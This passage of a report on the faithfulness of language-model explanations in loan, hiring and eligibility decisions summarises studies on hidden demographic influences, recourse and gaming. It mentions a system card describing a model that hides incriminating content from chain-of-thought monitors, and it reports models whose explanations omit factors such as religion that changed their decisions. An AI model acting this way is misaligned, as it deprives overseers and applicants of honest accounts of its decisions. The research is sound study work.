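In the loan task, the clearest example came from applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision had flipped. In one flipped pair, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the version it rejected and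 as outweighed by creditworthiness in the version it approved. Either explanation would have looked reasonable in a letter to the applicant, even though the financial details were identical.

The reported p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 in favour of the other. Religion affected the overall pattern, but a flip in a single pair doesn't prove that religion decided that case. Some applications are so close to the approval threshold that almost any edit, or just asking again, could change the answer.

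Other hidden influences on loan decisions were of similar size:

| Version with more approvals | Models | Difference in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |
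| Minority race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

The results for language and tone may matter most to applicants, because few people would suspect that these affect a decision. Someone who writes informal English could be refused a loan, receive a sensible explanation about her debts, and never learn that a more polished letter might have succeeded.

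In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women, and the same number favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In university admissions, the hidden influences also favoured women and minorities.

Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models' did. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. But in loan cases, its responses sometimes mentioned such facts only to dismiss them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", and the researchers counted a dismissal as a mention. The method therefore probably undercounts hidden influences, because it can miss cases where ethnicity affected a decision even though the response called it irrelevant.

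Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by secretly instructing one model to favour certain attributes, and it caught 85 percent of these planted biases. It has several weaknesses:

- The paired versions may still differ in ways nobody intended, even though the judge removed 42 percent of the suggested attributes. Such differences could affect even the direction of a result.
- It can find only the attributes that a language model thinks to suggest.
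- The model that checked for mentions agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples.
- A third of the reported effects have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real. The odds against the religion result arising by chance were about a million to one.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ask a different question in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and reach a more favourable conclusion. They reason that reading a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will decide in a similar case.

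One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. The tasks included predicting heart disease, a person's income and whether an employee would quit. The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two recorded features, producing 7,000 pairs. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, first without the explanation that model gave for its first answer and then with it.

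The main measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. Explanations helped on average for every model tested, with gains from 11 to 36.5 percent.

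To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain. This is some evidence that models have knowledge of their own decisions, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply by inferring a plausible reason for the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices by much the same kind of inference.

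Some explanations made predictions worse. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in 5.8 percent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

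These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. Debts and income settle most loan applications, so an explanation that describes how a model treats them will predict most of its decisions. Leaving out an influence that shifts approvals by 3.7 points makes those predictions barely less accurate. A lender's explanations could therefore be informative on average even if every one of them left out religious bias. The gains varied widely by subject, from 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes to 6 percent for moral dilemmas, and none of the seven tasks was a decision on an application for money.

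The evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves is also mixed. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour and the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so there was no sign of such knowledge. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none improved predictions beyond what another model could work out from the transcript alone. A funder therefore can't yet expect to replace an unreliable explanation by looking inside the model.

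### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

As Jacovi and Goldberg noted, any usable explanation leaves something out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard for faithfulness, requiring an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that tests with planted hints count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. They argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

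They began by reproducing the usual result. When a hint changed the answer of one of three small models, the chain of thought failed to mention it at least 80 percent of the time. They then ran further tests on those cases:

- They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. For one model and one type of hint, this changed the answer in 60 percent of cases, so the reasoning had mattered even though it didn't mention the hint. Most other combinations gave lower figures.
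- They asked for many responses instead of one. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's hint at least once. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.
- They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and attached it to the same question without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, which means that the hint had shaped the reasoning without appearing in it.

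This is good evidence that a chain of thought is often part of how the model reaches its answer, rather than added afterwards, but it is less reassuring for an applicant. Suppose the £600 leads the model to write that the tenant's finances look comfortable and that others need the money more. That reasoning may have produced the refusal, but she still can't see that the city counted a gift. She also gets one letter, not 16, and a caseworker would already have to know what to look for to pick out the response that mentions the gift.

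The distinction does matter legally, because American lenders have to disclose only the principal reasons for a refusal, so an explanation can omit minor factors and still comply. But in the hint experiments, the omitted factor had changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also relied on a weak automatic judge to detect mentions of the hint. The judge found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and most of those it reported weren't real. The researchers' findings held when they looked only at reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

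### Asking a model where its threshold lies

A funder might ask the model for the smallest change that would have altered the decision, rather than for a long explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can answer this question on simple tasks, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

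When asked for any change that would flip their answer, seven models usually gave one that worked. In the income task, 97 percent of the suggested changes did. But many changes were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46 percent of its suggestions were the largest house available, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

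When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, the models overcorrected by suggesting changes that were often too small. In the income task, only 36 percent of their suggestions changed the answer. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change that worked about 15 percent of the time.

In the rent case, a model with this weakness might report that the tenant would have qualified with no income at all, which is true but useless. If asked for the smallest change in income that would have qualified her, it might say £100 less, even though it would still have refused her at £2,200. The city can find the right figure as the researchers did, by rerunning the claim with different amounts.

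### The same refusal with a different name

Explanations might also vary with who the applicant is. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. The scenarios in each pair differed only in a demographic detail, usually conveyed by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it.

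Veldanda reports statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and the number of separate reasons. But the main tests use absolute differences, so if one explanation is ten words longer for a woman and the next is ten words longer for a man, both count as a disparity of ten. Almost any two texts differ, so these tests would show a disparity even if the models treated everyone equally on average.

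A table of signed differences is more informative because it shows the direction of each difference. Only 4 of its 25 comparisons are significant at the 5 percent level, and chance would produce about one. Women's explanations were about 17 words longer than men's and contained more points. Muslim applicants' explanations contained fewer points than Christian applicants', but this result comes from eight scenarios given to each of the five models. No human readers judged whether any explanation was better or more respectful than another. The study gives funders a reason to compare their own letters across groups, but it doesn't establish that language models generally give minority applicants worse explanations.

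For one of the measures, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. The models did so in all but four cases, which failed for technical reasons. A model that gives a caseworker persuasive reasons for refusing an application could probably have written reasons for approving it too.

### Making the decision fit the explanation

The removal method of Luo and colleagues deals with omissions by changing the decision to match the explanation. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. A second model lists the facts in the application and deletes those the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then decides again from the shortened application in a new session, so the deleted facts can't influence the result. The funder uses only this second response.

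Luo and colleagues measured how closely each fact's real effect on the answer matched how often the explanations credited it, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. With planted hints, the method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for a model called Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. The improvement was much smaller on questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, where nobody had planted a hint:

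| Model | Usual method | After removal | Removal plus answering in smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The margins of error in this table overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Removal cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B. That model credited different facts each time it answered, so the method kept deleting different things.

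The method can't correct an explanation that cites a factor with no effect. It also depends on the second model to identify and delete facts correctly, and it treats facts as independent even though removing one may change what the others mean.

A more serious risk for funders is that the second model could delete evidence that a refusal was wrong. Suppose the tenant's bank statement labels the £600 as a gift, but the model's first explanation mentions only a £600 deposit. The second model might delete the label as irrelevant and leave the deposit. The new refusal would then match its explanation better but still be wrong. Deleting facts the explanation leaves out makes sense for gender or religion, which shouldn't affect the decision anyway, but it is dangerous when the model has overlooked a fact that should.

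### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have replaced many of the models in these experiments, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Arcuschin and colleagues tested, and the newer models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a system that a funder buys today. But some funders may still use older models, especially ones like Gemma 3 that anyone can download and keep running.

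The problem persists in more recent models. Luo and colleagues measured scores of 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.12 for Gemma 4 12B, on a scale where 1 would mean always acknowledging a decisive hint. Greater ability doesn't reliably help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, very small models gave the least informative explanations, but among the leading companies' models there was no clear link between size and faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden influences on loan decisions in QwQ-32B, which its developers trained to reason at length, as in a similar model without that training.

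The reasoning of the most capable models may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, which a funder would have no reason to do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. A funder should therefore keep the chain of thought and check it for signs of trouble, but if the chain of thought doesn't mention religion, the funder shouldn't treat that as proof that religion didn't affect the decision.

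### Relying on the model's account

In an individual case, a funder can treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If the stated reason is the tenant's income, the city can delete or change each deposit and run the claim again, about 30 times for each version if the answers vary. To do this, the city must have kept the application, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The automated investigations by Karvonen and colleagues involved 5 to 15 edits each and cost about $1 to $2, much less than an hour of a caseworker's time.

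Such a check can confirm that the £600 changed the result, but not that nothing else did, because it covers only the facts somebody thought to change. If the scheme has clear rules, a caseworker should also compare the figures with the bank statement, which would reveal both that the refusal was wrong and what caused it. Without either check, the city has no good basis for presenting the model's account as the reason for its decision.

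A funder can run two versions of each past application through its model, changing one factor, and count how often the decision changes. It can then check how often the model's explanation mentions that factor in those cases. This would give the funder an error rate for its own system, which no single explanation could reveal, but it wouldn't show which rejection letters are wrong.

The number of applications limits what this kind of audit can find. Suppose a foundation has 200 past applications and its model has the same religious bias as Claude Sonnet 4. The foundation could expect about 28 decisions to flip, perhaps 18 one way and 10 the other. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven more than a tenth of the time, so the foundation could miss the bias. It could test more cases by generating synthetic applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. It could also delete names and religious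 affiliations before the model reads the applications, but it couldn't delete tone or fluency in English, which affect every sentence an applicant writes.

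## Does a true reason tell the applicant what to change?

A funder may know exactly why it rejected an applicant and still be unable to tell her how to succeed next time. The reason describes what counted against her, but fixing that might not get her accepted. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for loans.

### The smallest change that would have worked

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the application to succeed. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

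To find such a statement, the lender's software searches for an imaginary applicant who gets the desired result but otherwise resembles the real one as closely as possible:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the real applicant, *x′* the imaginary one, *f(x′)* the imaginary applicant's score and *y′* the score the real applicant needed. The first term penalises missing that score, and *d* measures how different the two applicants are. The software raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

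d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely input *k* varies in the lender's data. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £5,000 less. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for debt, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so the lender tells her to earn more. If another lender has the same MAD for debt but a MAD of £6,000 for income, the same pay rise has a distance of 2.5, so that lender tells her to owe less.

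Such explanations can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For both Black students in their examples, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction included changing their race to white. But race may have affected a decision even if the explanation doesn't mention it, because the explanation describes only one way the result could have been different.

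### Changes that a person can make

Nobody can follow advice to change race. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only for recourse, a change the applicant can make that would turn the refusal into an acceptance:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The change is *a*, acceptance is +1, and *A(x)* is the set of changes open to this applicant. The set includes gaining a doctorate but excludes losing one or becoming younger. In one hypothetical case, a refused applicant could get accepted by cutting her credit cards from five to three, reducing her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. For linear models, the software either finds the easiest change that would work or proves that none exists. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove that none exists, because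 it may have missed one.

One change can also cause another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes someone who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds her salary to five times her bank balance. Her total is $200,000, and the lender requires $225,000, so a counterfactual explanation would tell her to earn $25,000 more or to have $5,000 more in the bank. But if she saves 30 percent of her salary, a rise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000.

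Karimi and colleagues would have the lender trace each action's effects through a causal model, then choose the easiest action that would reverse the rejection. To do this, the lender must know how this applicant's savings depend on her salary. Wachter and colleagues left causes out of their method partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain.

### Advice that stops working

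Raising a credit score by 50 points can take months, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) was the first study of this problem. It showed, under simplifying assumptions, that advice requiring the smallest changes is the most likely to fail after an update, because it gets the applicant only just past the threshold. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) developed a method for finding advice that still works after a range of updates, and proved a limit on how much extra change this advice requires.

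In experiments on dozens of datasets, reported in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found that durable advice pushes people to resemble typical successful applicants, who mostly come from majority groups. It also tends to widen the gap between groups in how much applicants have to change. They suggest that lenders share the burden by training several models that predict about equally well at each update, then using the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If each model independently has a probability *p* of accepting someone who followed her advice, the chance that at least one of *k* models accepts her is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With *p* at 0.5 and three models, that is 87.5 percent. The lender can't offer every applicant those odds, because it uses one model for everybody, and the model that accepts one applicant may reject another who also followed the advice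 she was given.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) attribute a simpler remedy to Wachter and colleagues. The law could treat the lender's advice as a promise to accept anyone who follows it. That would protect applicants from updates, but lenders might respond by giving more demanding advice.

### What a short list of factors takes for granted

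Counterfactual explanations and the principal reasons in US credit notices both pick out a few factors and omit the rest. Barocas and colleagues argue that this helps applicants only under four assumptions, which often fail:

- **Each factor corresponds to something a person can do.** An applicant can raise her income by changing jobs, but that resets her length of employment, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a pay rise, both figures improve.
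- **The lender's data show which changes are comparable.** A change that looks small in the data may be very hard for this applicant.
- **The decision is separate from the rest of her life.** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in her old one to impress a lender.
- **The model is stable, answers only yes or no, and rewards every step in the right direction.** A model might prefer people with two to four years in a job to those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, and the change that gets her an expensive loan may not get her a cheap one.

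A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but she would have to give up her privacy to get that advice. The lender also chooses which advice to give, and it could tell her how to qualify for whichever loan earns the lender the most.

Principal reasons and counterfactuals can also point to different factors. The applicant who scored 180 on the three-factor scorecard was 20 points short. The comparisons in the commentary on Regulation B identify where she did worst, which may not be where she can most easily gain 20 points. But a notice that mentioned only the easiest change could hide that the decision depended largely on something she can't change, such as her race. Barocas and colleagues find this especially worrying because the law that requires the notices is meant to prevent discrimination.

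### Reason codes that lead nowhere

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose choosing the listed factors by how likely a change in each is to work. The responsiveness score of input *j* is:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = acceptance | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

*Aⱼ(x)* contains the changes an applicant *x* could make to input *j* alone, together with any knock-on effects. The paper's example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept her with two loans or none, but not with one, so loans score 2/3. Finding a guarantor would be enough alone, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it. The notice would list the guarantor first and leave age out. The basic score treats every possible change as equally likely, so a high score doesn't mean the change is easy.

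Cheon and colleagues tested ordinary reason codes by training models on three public lending datasets. On FICO's home-equity data, a logistic regression rejected 56.1 percent of applicants. Of those, 41.0 percent could have been approved by changing one input, and 36.8 percent only by changing several together. The other 22.2 percent couldn't have been approved at all.

The researchers then listed each refused applicant's top four inputs according to SHAP, the attribution method that many lenders use. In 77.3 percent of the lists, none of the four inputs, changed alone, would have got the applicant accepted. For LIME, the figure was 92.7 percent. Much of this was unavoidable, since no single change could have helped 59 percent of these applicants. But for almost half of those whom one change could have helped, SHAP's list included no useful input. When the researchers removed inputs that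 nobody can change and then chose the top four, SHAP's failure rate fell only to 70.3 percent.

An applicant may also need to know how far to change something, and in which direction. In another dataset, one person was using 99 percent of her available credit. The model would have accepted her below 50.4 percent or between 65.1 and 67.7 percent, so cutting her use to 66 percent would have worked, but 55 percent would not. Another applicant could succeed only by reducing her monthly income from 4,100 to 3,519 or less. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic for a real credit model to reward a lower income. The models in this experiment did so because nobody had required them to treat more income as better. Lenders can build that requirement into their own models.

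### The family that had two problems

Fixed eligibility rules avoid most of these complications because anyone can read them and they rarely change from month to month. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows that such rules can still produce true reasons that don't help the applicant. In the main example, a family applies for public housing under the rules of HUD, the US housing department. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in, and either fact alone disqualifies it.

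The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application and generated an explanation that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home. This failure differs from a model misreporting its own reasons, because coded rules made the decision and the model only described it.

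Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, with everything else held constant, would turn the refusal into an acceptance. In symbols, *x* is the application, *D(x)* the decision and *C(e)* the set of facts that explanation *e* cites. *G* contains the facts that define what the applicant is asking for, such as the type of student aid. Changing those would mean applying for something else, so the facts she may change are Δ = C(e) \ G. Then:

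RV(e) = 1 if and only if some *y* has D(y) = ALLOW and matches *x* on every fact outside Δ

For the family, Δ contains only its assets. Any *y* that matches the application on everything else still includes the home, so the decision is always DENY and RV is 0.

In this framework, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites nothing from one of the reasons, an applicant who changes only the cited facts will still be refused for that reason. If it cites a changeable fact from each, some change to those facts will remove every reason for refusal. An explanation that gives only one reason is therefore recourse-valid only if that reason shares a changeable fact with every other reason.

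Suppose a hardship fund refuses students who have no job, and also refuses anyone who has no job and more than £5,000 in savings. Both rules exclude a student with no job and £8,000 in savings. A letter citing only the rule about students is recourse-valid, because neither rule would apply if she got a job. But she might read it and leave her course instead, and the fund would refuse her again because of her savings. Recourse validity guarantees that some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, but the applicant may choose a different change.

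### Twenty models and 420 refusals

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of published rules into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance (SNAP), public housing and federal student aid. The 420 test cases included, for each set of rules, 30 refusals with one reason and 30 with two or more. Twenty language models received the rules, the application and the decision, and each wrote five explanations for each case and prompt. The larger models explained only the refusals with two or more reasons. Another model listed the facts cited in each of the 141,750 explanations, and a program calculated whether changing them could help.

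Much of the result was predictable from the rules. In six of the seven systems, at least 95 percent of the refusals with several reasons were cases where no single true reason could help the applicant. The exception was the system modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which the reasons overlapped.

Checking whether an explanation was true did almost nothing to identify the useful ones. An explanation is recourse-valid if acting on it would reverse the refusal. The study scored each check by the probability that it ranked a random recourse-valid explanation above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is equal to chance. Checking whether the program had actually applied the stated reason scored 0.49. Of the 17,859 explanations that set out one reason completely, 37 percent would have led to another refusal if the applicant had acted on them.

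When a refusal had only one reason, the small models scored 0.93 on the same check, because the explanation only had to cite that reason. Arunkumar V also cites user studies by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) in which each refusal had a single reason. In those studies, ordinary reason codes helped people get recourse as often as counterfactual explanations did.

Language models judged usefulness poorly when asked whether the reasons were correct. Three of them rated 84 to 89 percent of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When Arunkumar V asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A funder that uses one model to check another's letters should ask whether acting on the explanation would work, and should first test the checker on refusals where the funder already knows the answer.

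On refusals with several reasons, the five commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92 to 99 percent of the time. The 11 small open models, which anyone can download, did so 23 to 70 percent of the time. Reasoning before answering raised four open models from between 40 and 77 percent to between 89 and 99. All groups did worse as the reasons multiplied:

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Commercial models | Facts the applicant must change (average) |
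|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% | 4.5 |

The last row rests on only 34 cases. The third column shows the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt that asks the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. Across all refusals with several reasons, the added sentence raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90 percent. The commercial models gained at most 5 points. The small models' explanations became longer, and most of these models also cited more facts irrelevant to the refusal.

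Telling three of the small models to state exactly what the applicant would need to change barely affected recourse validity. The same three averaged 95 percent when the program worked out every reason and the prompt listed them. An agency with coded rules can do this, and it has good reason to. Gemma-4-31B, the best of the open models, gave recourse-valid explanations for all the public-housing refusals when it was given the rules, but for only 15 percent when it wasn't.

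### Following the advice as written

Arunkumar V also applied the changes that explanations proposed exactly and reran the program. When the prompt asked three small models what to change, 81 to 86 percent of explanations proposed something usable, but the advice worked only 17 to 21 percent of the time. Recourse validity for the same explanations was 25 to 34 percent.

Thirteen models also wrote explanations to the applicant, with no length limit. The advice in these explanations worked 8 to 56 percent of the time, compared with recourse validity of 37 to 95 percent. The thirteen included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna but not the three strongest models in the study, so the results don't show how often the strongest models' advice would work.

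The rules in the study are also simpler than real ones. Each program reduces the regulations to ten facts or fewer, and the SNAP version covers only people who live alone. The study samples every combination of facts with equal probability, whereas real applicants may rarely break four rules at once. Only one person, Arunkumar V, checked by hand which facts the explanations cited. On a sample of 200, the human and automatic readings gave the same verdict on recourse validity 95 percent of the time. Nobody checked the separate step that read the proposed changes, so the figures for advice as written are less certain.

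### When no change would help

Some applicants can't qualify whatever they do. If facts such as citizenship are treated as fixed, no change the applicant made would reverse 45 percent of the SNAP refusals that have several reasons, 70 percent of those for student aid and 86 percent of those for public housing. These are shares of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants. Arunkumar V didn't measure whether language models tell people in this position that nothing will help.

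Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who can't change the result, and notify developers or regulators instead. Notifying a regulator is sensible, but withholding the reasons would be a mistake, and US lenders have to provide them anyway. A fact the applicant can't change may be recorded wrongly, for example if an agency has listed a citizen as a foreigner, or the lender may have had no right to use it. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and do better next time, and only the last is impossible for these applicants.

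An honest notice would tell the applicant that nothing she changes can make her eligible, and why. For example, college graduates can't get a Pell Grant, a federal grant for undergraduates. A useful letter might read: "You can't qualify for a Pell Grant because you already have a bachelor's degree. Nothing you do now will change this. If our records are wrong, tell us and we will correct them." It could add that she may still qualify for a federal loan. The loan wouldn't count as recourse under the study's definition, because she would be applying for something else, but she would probably want to know about it.

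If the obstacle is temporary, the notice should give the date when it ends. HUD's bar after a drug-related eviction, for instance, lasts three years and has an exception for people who complete rehabilitation. A lender may replace its model, so it should say that no change would help "under the model we use today", and only if it has proved this. The method of Ustun and colleagues can prove it for a linear model.

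### More than four reasons

The four-reason limit recommended in Regulation B's commentary is often sensible for a credit score, because points gained on one factor can make up for points lost on another. Four may even be too many, since refused applicants in the home-equity data who could succeed with a single change had an average of 2.3 inputs worth listing.

When eligibility rules are independent, meeting one doesn't make up for breaking another. If a family breaks five rules and receives a letter listing four, it can fix all four, reapply and be refused again. Arunkumar V recommends giving applicants every reason for an eligibility decision or telling them that more than one applies. The second option is a poor substitute, because the family would expect another obstacle without knowing what it was. A complete letter to the public-housing family needs only two reasons and a clear statement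 that the family must deal with both before reapplying.

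## Does explaining rejections help applicants game the system?

When a housing agency tells a family that its assets are above the $100,000 limit, the family learns what to fix and what it could hide. Lenders and agencies often cite this risk when they keep their criteria secret. The risk is real, but its size depends on what the explanation reveals and how easily applicants can fake the relevant facts. The clearest evidence of harm comes from cases where people learned a whole scoring formula, which is far more than a refusal letter normally contains.

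### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing the information the system uses without changing the quality or need that the funder wants to measure. Suppose the family moves $20,000 into a cousin's account and reapplies. The family now looks poorer to the agency but can still spend the money, and it may take a home that the agency meant for someone else.

An improvement changes the quality or need that the score is meant to measure. If a lender rejects an applicant because of her debts and she pays off a credit card out of her wages, her score rises because she owes less.

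The same explanation can lead an applicant to improve her finances or only appear to. A borrower told that her card balance is too high could pay it off with her own money, or with an unrecorded loan from her cousin, which would leave her owing as much as before. A lender that sees only the card balance can't tell which she did.

Applicants can game a system without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by how many books their parents own, because children from homes with more books tend to do better. Parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. They have broken no rule, but the school can no longer learn much about the child from the number of books. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people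 aim at it.

### A game between funder and applicant

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. First the funder publishes a rule *f*, which gives each application a 1 for acceptance or a −1 for rejection. Then the applicant, whose honest application is *x*, may submit a different one, *y*, at a cost of *c(x, y)*. She picks the *y* that maximises:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more to the applicant than rejection, so she fakes only if the burden of faking is less than 2. The funder aims to make the decision that would have been right for her honest application.

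Suppose a fund scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose honest score is 50 or more deserve a grant. The grant is worth 10 to each applicant, but the effort and risk of faking take away 2 for every faked point. If the fund announces a pass mark of 50, someone at 46 can fake four points and still come out ahead by 2 (10 − 8). Someone at 44 would have to fake six points and would lose 2 overall, so she doesn't bother. Everyone less than five points short fakes the difference, so the fund accepts everyone above 45.

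The fund could raise the pass mark to 55. Only people with honest scores above 50 can then fake enough points to reach it, so the fund again accepts almost exactly the people who deserve a grant, as long as everyone who needs to cheat does. An applicant with an honest score of 52 deserves a grant, but the fund will reject her unless she fakes three points.

Suppose 100 applicants have honest scores spread evenly between 50 and 55, and 30 of them refuse to cheat. The fund wrongly rejects those 30. The other 70 fake an average of 2.5 points each, at a total cost of 350, to get the funding they would have received if nobody cheated. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also uses a pass mark of 50 to show how the threat of cheating forces fully qualified people to make extra effort.

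Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as when parents just pay for each extra book. They proved that the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for costs in general. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little. But the funder in their model cares only about accuracy, so what qualified people spend to reach the higher mark doesn't count against the rule.

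### Who pays for a higher pass mark

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli and colleagues (2018) call this expense the social burden, meaning what qualified people have to spend to be accepted. They proved that when an institution gains by making its rule harder to game, the burden on applicants rises. In the example, the burden was zero at a pass mark of 50.

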